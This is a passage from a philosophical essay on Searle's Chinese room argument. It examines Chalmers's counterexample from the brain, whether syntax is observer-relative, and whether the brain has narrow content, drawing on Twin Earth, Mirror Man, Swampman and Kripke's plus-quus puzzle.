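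2. The brain works entirely by operations on formally defined tokens.

The rest of the argument can stay as it was, but the new second premise is a much stronger claim than that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Chalmers may well be right that neurons' behavior doesn't depend on what their signals mean. That isn't enough to establish the premise, because the stone's behavior doesn't depend on meaning either, and the stone has no tokens.

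It is hard to say whether the brain has tokens. Turing thought that the nervous system was certainly not a "discrete-state machine", one that moves between a limited number of distinct states as an abacus does. He pointed out that a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. Chalmers could reply that tokens need not be all-or-nothing, since he counts the units in his neural networks as tokens even though they may be active to different degrees. But if tokens can vary by degrees, it is less obvious why the stone's height above the ground isn't one too. Searle eventually concluded that nothing is a symbol unless some observer treats it as one.

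So a defender of the exclusion claim can still try to separate brains from chips, but only by arguing that chips have formal tokens and brains don't. The defender can't separate them by saying that brains just obey the laws of physics, because chips do too, or by saying that chips follow rules as people do, because chips don't understand any rules.

### Laws that involve chance or that no computer could follow

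On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some laws of physics give only the probabilities of what will happen. A physicist can calculate the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but she cannot say whether it will. If events like this affect neurons, the brain's rules are not "iron-clad" in the sense of determining exactly what will happen.

Chalmers's argument doesn't require the laws of physics to be deterministic, because a law that gives only probabilities can be just as independent of meaning as one that gives certainties. Suppose the rules in the Chinese room sometimes required the man to roll a die to choose between two characters. His answers would be less predictable, but he would understand no more Chinese than before. Many ordinary computer programs also use random numbers, and nobody thinks this stops them from being programs.

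Another objection is that the laws governing the brain might not be computable, so no computer program could work out their consequences. According to Chalmers, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose held in 1989 that no algorithm can capture certain causal properties of the mind. If so, the brain may do things that no computer could reproduce. This would count against strong AI, because there might be no right program for a computer to run.

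Even if the brain followed rules that no computer could follow, this would not save the exclusion claim, which is about rules in general and not only those a programmer could write. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A physical device that could somehow do this would be following a rule that no computer could follow. But its answer in each case would still depend only on the marks that made up the program, and not on what anyone meant by them.

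Someone could narrow the exclusion claim to cover only rules that a computer can follow. Then, if Penrose were right about the brain, Chalmers would lose his counterexample. But Searle could not consistently make this reply, because he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain. He compared this to simulating the weather or the New York stock market.

Laws that depend on meaning, like the librarian's rule for shelving books about whales, would be a problem for Chalmers. A neuron that obeyed such a law might respond differently to two physically identical signals because they were about different things. Nothing in physics suggests that such neurons exist.

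## Whether a physical process is ever purely formal

Chalmers's repaired argument succeeds only if the brain works by operating on formal tokens. Searle came to think that no amount of research on neurons could establish whether it does, because nothing physical is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. If he is right, the brain has no syntax of its own, so it can't be an example of a syntactic system that has meaning.

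### Syntax as something people assign

In 1980, Searle conceded that the brain is a digital computer, on the grounds that everything is. He saw no difficulty then in calling a computer syntactic. By his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he thought he should have noticed a problem with this ten years earlier.

The problem starts with the range of things that could serve as computers. A manufacturer can make carburetors out of brass or steel but not pigeons, because a carburetor has to produce certain physical effects. Computers don't seem to have this limit. Searle mentions that the philosopher Ned Block described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and that Pylyshyn suggested training pigeons to peck as a Turing machine. The parts only need to be things that someone can treat as 0s and 1s and that change in the order the program requires.

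From this Searle argued, in outline:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. No physical feature, such as mass or voltage, makes something a symbol.
3. Therefore, something is a symbol only if someone uses it or treats it as one.
4. Therefore, nothing computes just because of its physics.
5. Therefore, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, although anyone may describe it as one.

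He compares symbols with chairs. A hiker may find a boulder shaped like a chair and sit on it, but it wasn't serving as a chair before anyone used it.

Searle used the wall behind him to show how easy it is to find a program in something. He claimed that some pattern in the movements of its many molecules has the same form as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the textbook definition of computation, then, the wall was running WordStar. If it was big enough, it was also running every other program, including any that the brain runs. He said the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers in this sense too.

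Searle stopped saying that the brain is a digital computer, but he didn't deny it either. He thought the question had no clear meaning, like the question of whether the brain is an abacus. He believed the Chinese room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

Chalmers's counterexample would then fail, because the brain would have its own content but only the syntax that people assign to it. But Searle says that the hardware of ordinary computers also has only the syntax that its users assign to it. If the exclusion claim covers only systems with a syntax of their own, it applies to nothing, and it gives no reason to think that computers lack meaning. If it also covers systems with an assigned syntax, it covers the brain as soon as somebody describes the brain in 0s and 1s, and the counterexample succeeds.

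Searle could try to distinguish computers from brains by pointing out that only computers have users. When engineers say that a circuit computes, he knows who is interpreting it, but when psychologists say that the visual system computes an object's distance, he asks who the user is and suspects them of imagining a little man in the head. Yet people have used one another as computers. "Computer" was once a job title, and a firm that paid a woman to do long division all day was using her as one, though she still had thoughts while she worked.

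### Whether a wall can run WordStar

Chalmers (2002), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replied that walls do not run WordStar, and that Searle thought they did only because his definition of implementation was too weak. For Chalmers, a physical system implements an abstract program if the way the system's states cause one another mirrors the way the program's states follow one another.

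Suppose a program's rules require a machine in state *S* that receives input *I* to go into state *S′* and give output *O′*. Let *f* be a mapping that pairs the states, inputs and outputs of a physical system with those in the program. The system implements the program only if this holds for every rule:

If *f*(*s*) = *S* and *f*(*i*) = *I*, then being in *s* and receiving *i* reliably causes the system to enter a state *s′* and produce an output *o′*, where *f*(*s′*) = *S′* and *f*(*o′*) = *O′*.

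The word "reliably" matters most here because a program specifies what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Suppose a child presses a lamp's on/off button once a second, and the lamp goes off, on, off, on. Someone could watch a wall for the same four seconds and label its successive molecular states "off", "on", "off" and "on", matching the lamp's history perfectly. But if the child had stopped pressing after two seconds, the lamp would have stayed on, and we can't tell from the labels whether the wall would have done anything similar.

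The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system implements every program of a certain simple kind. His method was to label the system's successive physical states as states of the program. Chalmers objected that this guarantees only that the states came in the right order on one occasion.

Real programs are also much more complicated than a lamp. A word processor has many parts that change together, so Chalmers requires each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. He considers a program whose state has 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and its rules determine what must follow each of them. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all the rules is less than

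1 / (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰)

This number is less decisive than it looks, because someone who wants to find WordStar in a wall can search through every possible labeling, including very contrived ones, rather than pick one at random. Chalmers admits that nobody can rule out a labeling that works, since for all we know every proton has an infinitely rich inner structure. He also repaired Putnam's argument for programs that take no input, and concluded from this that such programs are too simple to be models of the mind. But Searle only asserted that his wall contained the right pattern, and gave no reason to think the wall would have responded correctly if someone had typed a different letter.

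The British biologist John Maynard Smith made a more down-to-earth objection in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that people can use a computer to simulate digestion, the weather or an airplane landing, but they can't use a digestive tract to simulate airplanes or the weather. So something isn't a computer just because it can be described in computational terms. Chalmers agrees that a computer has to be programmable, and he isn't sure that the brain counts as a computer, but he thinks this doesn't matter because his view requires only that the brain implement some complex computations.

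Searle said in his address that a better definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* quotes a passage from Searle's 1992 book in which he agreed that there must be "a causal structure sufficient to warrant counterfactuals". A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, for example if the child had left the button alone. But Searle thought the deeper problem remained, because even the right causal structure would not be a computation until someone interpreted it as one.

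### What the labels add

Searle's argument is most open to attack where it moves from "physics does not define symbols" to "symbols depend on observers." Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, examines several of Searle's arguments for this step and concludes that their key premises need more support. According to White, Endicott also complained that Searle uses "intrinsic" in too many senses, sometimes to mean that a property can be defined in physical terms and sometimes to mean that it is real.

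A property can be missing from physics without depending on an observer. Physics has no definition of a predator, but a fox is one whether or not anybody calls it that. Preston makes the same point about the heart in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, since it pumps blood without anyone having to treat it as a pump. A property can also be relative to something and still be real. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, whether or not anyone observes her.

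Preston nevertheless thinks that Searle was partly right. A computer's designers had to decide which of its electrical states would count as 0 and which as 1, and they could have decided the other way. He compares this with money. There is an objective answer to whether a piece of paper is currency, but it depends on something that a central bank did. He doesn't think that a device computes only when someone is watching it, since a chair that nobody has ever sat on is still a chair.

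An ordinary logic gate shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose a gate outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If engineers let high stand for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If they let high stand for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes "or". The circuit is the same in both cases, so no one could tell from its physics alone which function it was computing.

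If neurons are like this, Searle and Preston may be right that nothing in the brain computes "and" rather than "or" by itself. But Chalmers's example only requires that the parts respond to one another without regard to meaning. The gate's output depends on its inputs in the same way under either labeling, or none. Searle even allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a text editor at work, but he won't call the pattern a computation unless someone interprets it as one.

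It is also doubtful that labels always need a person to assign them. White, following Endicott, gives the example of DNA. Cells group its chemical bases in threes, and each triple stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Nothing about a triple itself makes it stand for one amino acid rather than another, so the code is arbitrary in much the same way as the engineers' labels. Yet it worked for billions of years before anyone observed it. Searle could reply that "stands for" is just our way of describing chemistry, but he would then have to explain why the same reply doesn't apply to neurons and thoughts.

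### Programs on paper and programs that run

Chalmers endorses another reason to doubt that the brain is purely formal. A program printed on paper is a string of marks that has a syntax but does nothing. When a machine runs the program, its circuits and voltages affect one another, much as neurons do. "Syntax may not be sufficient for semantics," Chalmers writes, "but the right kind of causation is." He therefore accuses Searle of confusing a program, which is a syntactic object, with its implementation, a physical system that may have meaning because of what goes on inside it.

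In his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers made the point with a parody of Searle's argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A recipe card is not crumbly, but it does not follow that following the recipe is not enough to make something crumbly. That inference moves from what is written on the card to what happens when someone uses it. Searle's argument that running a program is not enough to produce meaning has the same form, so he needs the further premise that running a program guarantees nothing, apart from its syntax, that could produce meaning.

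The parody doesn't show that this premise is false. A recipe specifies flour and butter as well as steps, so someone who mixes sand and glue has not followed it. A program specifies no ingredients. It can run on silicon or on pigeons, so if meaning depends on the material, running the program doesn't guarantee that the right material is there. But the parody does show that Searle has to argue for the premise and can't rely on the word "syntactic" to establish it.

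The view that implementations are not syntactic also causes trouble for Chalmers's own example. In 1992 he called the brain a syntactic system that has meaning. But the brain is as physical as anything that runs a program, so if implementations are not syntactic, neither is the brain. Chalmers then loses his counterexample to the claim that syntactic systems cannot have meaning, but that claim no longer threatens computers, because a running computer isn't syntactic either. If "syntactic" can instead describe a physical thing whose behavior follows a formal pattern, a running computer is syntactic, but the brain may well be too. Searle's opponents can accept either sense. A sense of "purely formal" that fits a working computer but not a working brain would hurt their case, but neither the wall nor the printed program provides one.

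Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, objects to the premise that programs are purely syntactic. He thinks Searle assumes that a machine runs a program whenever its inner states follow the program's pattern. On that account, programming a machine determines only how its states relate to one another. But running a program could also require certain states to have the right causes outside the machine. For example, a machine might count as running a particular program only if red objects cause one input state and round objects cause another.

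Running such a program would guarantee connections with the world as well as relations among symbols, so the insufficiency claim would not apply to it. Melnyk claims only that Searle has given no reason to rule out this account. Searle takes his definition from Turing, but Melnyk finds nothing in Turing's two best-known papers that excludes connections with the outside world. Melnyk also thinks his account explains why it sounds wrong to say that a wall is running WordStar. He suggests that the idea would make sense if someone had connected the wall to a keyboard and a printer.

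Melnyk's account is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks programs cannot have external content, but it helps less with internal content. A machine's links with red objects depend on its surroundings, and a brain in a vat would lack them. Melnyk also accepts that if running a program only requires the right inner pattern, no program guarantees a mind. A logician can let the same letter stand for "is tall" or "is mortal" without changing her rules, and he thinks a machine's inner states could likewise stand for different things while its rules stay the same. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks the right inner pattern is enough for everything in the mind that does not depend on the environment.

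### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Searle had faced something like Chalmers's view in 1980. His critics proposed a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They asked how she could understand the story if the machine does not. Searle called this the "brain simulator reply" and thought it was odd coming from believers in strong AI, because the attraction of their view was supposed to be that they could understand the mind without finding out how the brain works.

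Searle answered by replacing the computer with water pipes. A man who knows no Chinese operates a huge arrangement of pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. When he receives some Chinese characters, he looks up in an English rulebook which valves to turn. After he has turned them all, the answer comes out in Chinese at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone is tempted to say that they understand it together, he suggests letting the man do the whole thing in his imagination.

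Searle argued that the pipes reproduce only the "formal shadow" of the brain. He wrote that a formal pattern has no causal powers except the power to produce the next stage of the pattern when the machine is running. Any other powers belong to the material, and someone can always run the same program on a material that lacks them. He cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

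The argument is that the brain produces meaning through its causal powers, but any program can run on something without those powers, so no program guarantees meaning. This is a better argument than the one about walls because it doesn't depend on what anyone calls syntax. It also supplies the premise that the recipe parody showed Searle needs.

Searle says that water pipes lack the right powers because they, like stones and toilet paper, are "the wrong kind of stuff". Yet in the same paper he allows that Martians might have thoughts even though their brains are made of something quite different from ours. He calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. It isn't obvious why the question should already be settled for pipes.

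In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle explained that his principle about causal powers was meant to be a tautology. Airplanes don't need feathers, but they must share with birds the power to overcome gravity. Likewise, anything that produces a mind must share with brains the power to produce one. The principle is hard to deny, but it doesn't determine which materials have that power. To rule out the pipes, Searle has to rely on the intuition that they don't understand Chinese, which people who accept the systems reply don't share.

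Searle had denied that a computer must lack consciousness because it has transistors instead of neurons, but he had also denied that the arrangement of the parts is enough. Maynard Smith asked him what else the power to produce meaning could depend on. Searle would probably answer that it depends on what the parts can do, as an airplane's flight depends on lift and not on feathers or a diagram of a bird. Engineers can say what power flight requires, but nobody can yet do this for meaning, so nobody can check whether water pipes have the power meaning requires.

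### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thinks the relevant causal power is the one Searle dismisses, the power to produce the next stage of the pattern. He calls the way a system's parts affect one another its "causal topology", and a property an "organizational invariant" if it stays the same under every change that preserves the causal topology.

Most properties don't survive such changes. If surgeons replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop digesting food. Searle often said that a computer simulation of a rainstorm will not leave anyone drenched. Chalmers can agree, but he argues that minds are different, and that a system with the same pattern as a mind has a mind.

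Like the functionalists, he defines states such as beliefs by their causal roles. Anything with the same pattern as a believer's brain has states with the same roles, so it has the same beliefs, apart from whatever depends on the environment. Searle would reject this definition. He wrote in 1980 that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content and not by its form, so for him a state could have the right role and still not be about rain.

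Chalmers doesn't think anyone can define conscious experience by its role, so he uses a different argument to show that a chip with the same pattern as a brain would have the same experiences. He supposes the opposite, that the chip's experiences would be different. Surgeons could turn the brain into the chip by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. For example, one might see a tomato as red and the other might see it as blue.

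Suppose the surgeons go back to the one that sees red and install the chips beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two. Each flip of the switch changes how the tomato looks to the patient, from red to blue or back again. But the chips send the same signals as the neurons, so she behaves the same way throughout. She never says the color has changed, and nothing in her brain responds as if it had. Chalmers finds it absurd that her experience could change so dramatically without her being able to notice, and he concludes that the material makes no difference.

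This argument is about consciousness, whereas Pylyshyn's thought experiment was about meaning. His chips also send the same signals as the neurons they replace, but they were supposed to remove meaning. He didn't include a switch between the neurons and the chips, and adding one makes Searle's view harder to believe. Suppose a woman in a restaurant asks for a hamburger. If Searle is right, she means it while the neurons are connected, but the word means nothing to her when the chips take over. Someone could flip the switch several times while she was ordering, and she would still say the same words.

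Searle could reply that noticing a loss of meaning is itself a meaningful thought, so the chips might take that away too. This would be a fair answer if the switch replaced her whole brain at once, but more than nine-tenths of her brain stays the same when someone flips it. It seems strange, though not impossible, that this part would fail to register the change. Chalmers assumes that noticing something means responding to it in a certain way, and Searle has no reason to grant that, since he doesn't define belief that way either.

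It is also possible that no chip could do a neuron's job. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, Searle's name for the view that mental states are biological phenomena like digestion. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way engineers separate software from hardware. If he is right, a chip that sent the right signals in every situation might have to copy much of the cell's chemistry. The switch would then prove less than Chalmers hoped, because the two circuits would be less different.

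In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block raises the possibility that consciousness requires the particular biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, and not just the computations. This is close to Searle's view, but Block and Seth are writing about consciousness. Biology could matter to whether a person feels pain without mattering to whether her thoughts are about Kansas City. Searle applied his argument to both consciousness and meaning, so evidence that consciousness needs biology would support only part of what he claimed.

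If Chalmers is right, however, the pattern of causes in a brain is enough for its internal content, and a computer with the same pattern would have the same content. That would refute the insufficiency claim, at least for causal sufficiency, which the brain alone could not do. But the refutation works only if internal content exists, and Chalmers leaves that open when he says that the pattern determines the narrow content of a belief "if this exists".

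## Whether the brain has content of its own, apart from its surroundings

Chalmers says that the brain has internal content if any system does. He had good reason to include the "if", because many philosophers doubt that any system has such content, and his counterexample fails if none does. Physical duplicates would share any internal content they had, so the question is whether there is any content that they must share.

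According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, most people who considered the question would probably think that all the content of their thoughts was independent of their surroundings. Descartes imagined that his experiences and beliefs could be exactly the same even if the world were nothing like he believed. Searle's brain in a vat is a modern version of the same idea.

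### The brain in the vat

Suppose surgeons move a woman's brain into a vat while she sleeps, and a computer sends it the signals her body would have sent. She wakes and thinks there is a cup of tea beside her bed. Searle would say that she is thinking just what she would have thought at home, except that the thought is now false.

But her thought can be false in this way only if it is about tea, and the example doesn't explain what makes it about tea. Perhaps the reason is that she drank a lot of it before the operation. A brain that has always been in a vat is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued in 1981 that such a brain might think in something that sounded like English but wasn't. Its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats, because it had never had anything to do with either, so it could not wonder whether it was a brain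 in a vat.

Searle could reply that the brain's thoughts are about the world as it seems to the brain, whether or not that world exists. Chalmers mentions this option in a footnote, using Dennett's term "notional world". But Putnam would ask what makes the notional world one that contains tea. The vat example vividly illustrates Searle's view, but people who don't already hold that view can describe the same case differently.

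### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument against internal content dates from 1975. He imagined an ordinary man called Oscar living on Earth in about 1750, before anyone knew the chemical structure of water. Somewhere else is Twin Earth, which is exactly the same except that the liquid in its lakes, rain and taps has a different structure, which Putnam called XYZ. Nobody in 1750 could have told XYZ from H₂O. Twin Earth has its own Oscar, who also calls the local liquid "water".

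In outline, the argument is:

1. Oscar uses "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the liquid in his lakes, even though he doesn't know what that nature is.
2. The liquid in his lakes is H₂O, so his word refers to H₂O.
3. For the same reason, Twin Oscar's word refers to XYZ.
4. Oscar and Twin Oscar are exactly alike inside.
5. Therefore, what is inside a speaker does not determine what his words refer to.
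6. The meaning of a word does determine what it refers to.
7. Therefore, what is inside a speaker does not determine what his words mean.

Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" He was writing about words, but other philosophers soon applied the argument to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or heard of water, so he seems unable to believe anything about it.

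The two Oscars can't be exactly alike, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam had other examples without this problem, such as a planet where aluminum and molybdenum have changed places. The first premise is easier to doubt, because people in 1750 may have used "water" for anything clear and drinkable that fell as rain, in which case the word meant the same on both planets. Putnam's supporters reply that when chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they discovered what people had been talking about all along.

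The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that other people also affect what a person thinks. In his example, a man wrongly believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with exactly the same internal history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. There the man's belief might be true, so it must be a different belief. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so the argument applies to more than substances with a hidden chemistry.

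Gabriel Segal, who thinks that all content is internal, finds it odd to say that Burge's man has the concept of arthritis. He would say that the man has a concept of his own, which covers aches in the thigh, and has attached the wrong word to it. Segal also points out that people can think about kinds of things that don't exist. Eighteenth-century chemists reasoned carefully about phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off. There was no phlogiston for their thoughts to get their content from, but those thoughts still explain which experiments they did. If a chemist's thoughts about phlogiston could guide her without any phlogiston, perhaps her thoughts about water could guide her in the same way on either planet.

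### What the two Oscars might share

Many philosophers say that a thought has both kinds of content. They accept that Oscar is thinking about H₂O and Twin Oscar about XYZ, but they think the two men's thoughts also share some content. When either man is thirsty, he goes to the tap because of what he believes. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that the content that explains this behavior must be the content they share, because what a belief can cause depends only on what is inside the believer.

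Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be so similar that a surgeon could swap them, but a biologist would still count them as different organs. Fodor later stopped thinking that internal content mattered to psychology.

A puzzle from Kripke gives a better reason to believe that the brain has content of its own. Pierre grows up in France hearing about a beautiful city called Londres, and he believes that it is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He doesn't realize that London is Londres. If content depends only on which city his beliefs are about, the two beliefs contradict each other, yet Pierre has made no mistake in reasoning. It is natural to say that London seems to him to be two different places, and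 that this is part of what he believes.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts that we need to describe the world as Pierre sees it. But he doubts that this description will be independent of Pierre's surroundings, since how things seem to Pierre may depend on the people and places he has known.

It is also difficult to say what the shared content is. One suggestion is that both Oscars are thinking of "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here". But someone could invent a Twin Earth for "liquid" or "lake" too, and for the words used to define them. Another suggestion is to treat internal content as a function, a rule that gives an external content for each set of surroundings. If *n* is the internal content of Oscar's belief, then:

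*n*(Earth) = that H₂O is wet

*n*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

The brain almost certainly has internal content in this sense, but the computer in the Chinese room might have it too. If the computer's symbols would come to be about hamburgers in one environment and about something else in another, then the same kind of function already describes them. Searle could hardly accept this as the meaning he had in mind, since the man in the room would know nothing about it.

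### Mirror Man

In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that internal content is of little use, without denying that it exists. Their *Précis of narrow content* (2020) points out that someone could assign the same content to every thought. Exact duplicates would then always share their content, but nobody would learn anything from it. So they ask whether internal content can serve any purpose, such as helping to determine which thoughts are true.

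Two duplicates in identical offices each think "I am in room 250", but one of them is in room 251. Their internal content is the same, yet only one thought is true. This challenges the idea of internal content, but most people who believe in it can accept the case, because they think the same content can be true for one person and false for another, or true at one time and false at another.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore invented Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He has two thoughts at once, one in each half of his brain, and he would express both as "Kit is human". The left thought is about a person standing to his left, and the right one is about a wax figure standing to his right. The thoughts are exactly alike, and so are their relations to everything else inside him, so they have the same internal content. But the left thought is true and the right one is false,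 although the same man has both at the same moment.

Critics have offered several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anandi Hattiangadi suggested that the two halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers. Chalmers suggested that mirror images are not exactly alike, and that content could depend on which particular thought it belongs to while still being internal enough to be interesting. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objected that the book fails to distinguish thoughts that use words like "I" and "here" from other thoughts. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, by contrast, thinks the case against internal content becomes stronger in a more traditional framework.

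Mirror Man is a problem for anyone who wants internal content to determine which thoughts are true. The argument from the brain requires only that some content depend on the inside of the head. Whether a thought with that content is true can still depend on the surroundings.

### Content from conscious experience

Some philosophers think that internal content comes from consciousness. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that what an experience is like has nothing to do with what it is about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

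1. Much of our mental life has content that depends only on what our experience is like.
2. What our experience is like depends only on what is inside us.
3. Therefore, much of our mental life has content that depends only on what is inside us.

In later work with George Graham, they supported both premises with another brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. Aliens build an exact copy of your brain and connect it to a computer, which feeds it signals that keep it matching yours. The copy would plausibly have experiences like yours. If you were looking at a red tomato, it would seem to the copy that something red and round was in front of it. The copy's experience would therefore already represent the world as being a certain way, and the copy would be wrong about it.

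The argument is most convincing for perception. It is less clear that believing interest rates will rise feels like anything, or that it would feel different if the belief were about rents. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nobody has established that content varies with experience in the way the argument requires, and they doubt that experience determines any content outside perception. Angela Mendelovici, in her book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), also traces meaning to consciousness, but she accepts that most thoughts have rather little conscious content. She thinks that thoughts get the rest of their content from people taking them to have it.

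Searle's view was close to this. Chalmers notes that by 1990 Searle held that a mental state has content only if it is conscious or could become so. Dennett complained that Searle's real subject was therefore consciousness, not semantics.

If this view is right, the brain has internal content, and Chalmers can use the brain as his counterexample. But then whether a computer can have internal content depends on whether it can be conscious, and it is no longer obvious why Searle needs to mention syntax.

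### Swampman

Other philosophers explain content by history. Ruth Millikan starts from the functions of bodily organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. In the same way, a state of a frog's brain may be about food because it helped the frog's ancestors catch food. On this account, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, because the state occurred when no food was there. Dretske thought that an animal's own learning could also give its states functions.

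The test case for these theories is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. In the story, lightning destroys Davidson near a swamp and also creates Swampman, an exact copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, goes to his house and seems to write philosophy there. No one can tell the difference. But Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognize the friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word.

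Searle would have to disagree, since he thought that duplicating the causes of thought would duplicate the effects. Many people's first reaction is also that Swampman thinks. If he heard someone shout that the house was on fire, he would run outside and call the fire department, and it seems strange to say that he believed nothing while doing so.

This reaction isn't decisive, because what some things are depends on their history. If the lightning had also produced a perfect copy of a twenty-dollar bill, the copy would be counterfeit even if shopkeepers accepted it. A stomach, however, would digest food even if lightning had made it. The two sides disagree about whether a belief is more like the bill or the stomach.

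If Millikan and Dretske are right about all content, no brain has internal content. An ordinary computer would also have one advantage over Swampman, because engineers designed its states to do particular jobs, whereas Swampman's states have no history when he leaves the swamp.

### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett accepts that functions come from history, but he thinks this is as true of people as of machines. His example is a vending machine in the United States that goes into a certain state whenever someone puts in a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where it sells drinks for a local coin that it cannot distinguish from a quarter. The same state now registers the local coin, and accepting a quarter would be a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

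Most people would say that the machine's state has only the meaning its users give it. Dennett thinks that human thoughts get their meaning in much the same way, except that natural selection designed us. Searle believed that meaning given by something else must eventually come from something that has meaning of its own. Dennett denies this, since he thinks natural selection gave our thoughts their meaning without having any thoughts itself.

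Calling human meaning "derived" may be misleading if it does not derive from anything that has meaning. But Dennett's main point does not depend on that word. If a state's meaning always depends on what the state is for, and nothing inside the head determines what it is for, then a brain by itself has no more meaning than the vending machine.

### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a more general doubt in 1982, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

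*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to find a fact that refutes it. Her past answers don't refute it, because plus and quus give the same results for every sum she has done. If she says that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the skeptic can ask how she knows that "count" didn't mean something equally strange that matches counting only for small heaps.

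She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that her dispositions are limited, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, while plus is defined for all of them. He also objects that she is disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions fit a function that gives the wrong answers, but she still means plus and gets some sums wrong. Her dispositions determine what she will say but not what she ought to say, which is what the skeptic asked about.

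This looks like Searle's argument that the symbols in the Chinese room have no meaning of their own because they fit more than one reading. If that inference is good, the skeptic can draw the same conclusion about the woman's thoughts. Connecting her to the world doesn't obviously help either, because she can't bump into the plus function as she can a table. If the skeptic is right, neither brains nor computers mean anything definite.

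One reply, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that some meanings are more natural than others, and that when two fit a person's behavior equally well, she means the more natural one. Plus treats all numbers alike, whereas quus changes arbitrarily at 57, so the woman means plus. This reply doesn't appeal to her surroundings, so it leaves room for internal content. But it seems to work just as well for a pocket calculator, so Searle could not use it to show that only the woman means plus.

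### Connecting a computer to the world

If all content is external, Chalmers's counterexample fails, because the brain has no internal content. The exclusion claim is then trivially true, as it is on Dennett's view. But it is as true of brains as of computers, so it gives no reason to think that brains can mean things and computers can't. If someone broadens the claim to say that no rule-following system has content of any kind, the brain is again a counterexample, provided that it follows rules, because people have thoughts about water and London.

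The robot reply also becomes much more attractive. A child learns what a hamburger is by seeing and eating hamburgers, and a robot with cameras and arms might learn in a similar way. Fodor defended a version of this reply but admitted that nobody knew which connections with the world were the right ones.

Searle first answered that the robot reply concedes his point, since it adds something to the manipulation of symbols. He was right, because if meaning requires the right connections with the world, running a program is not enough for it. But it doesn't follow that a programmed robot could not understand anything.

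Searle argued that connecting the system to its surroundings would add no understanding, because a man manipulating symbols inside a robot's skull would still not know what they were about.

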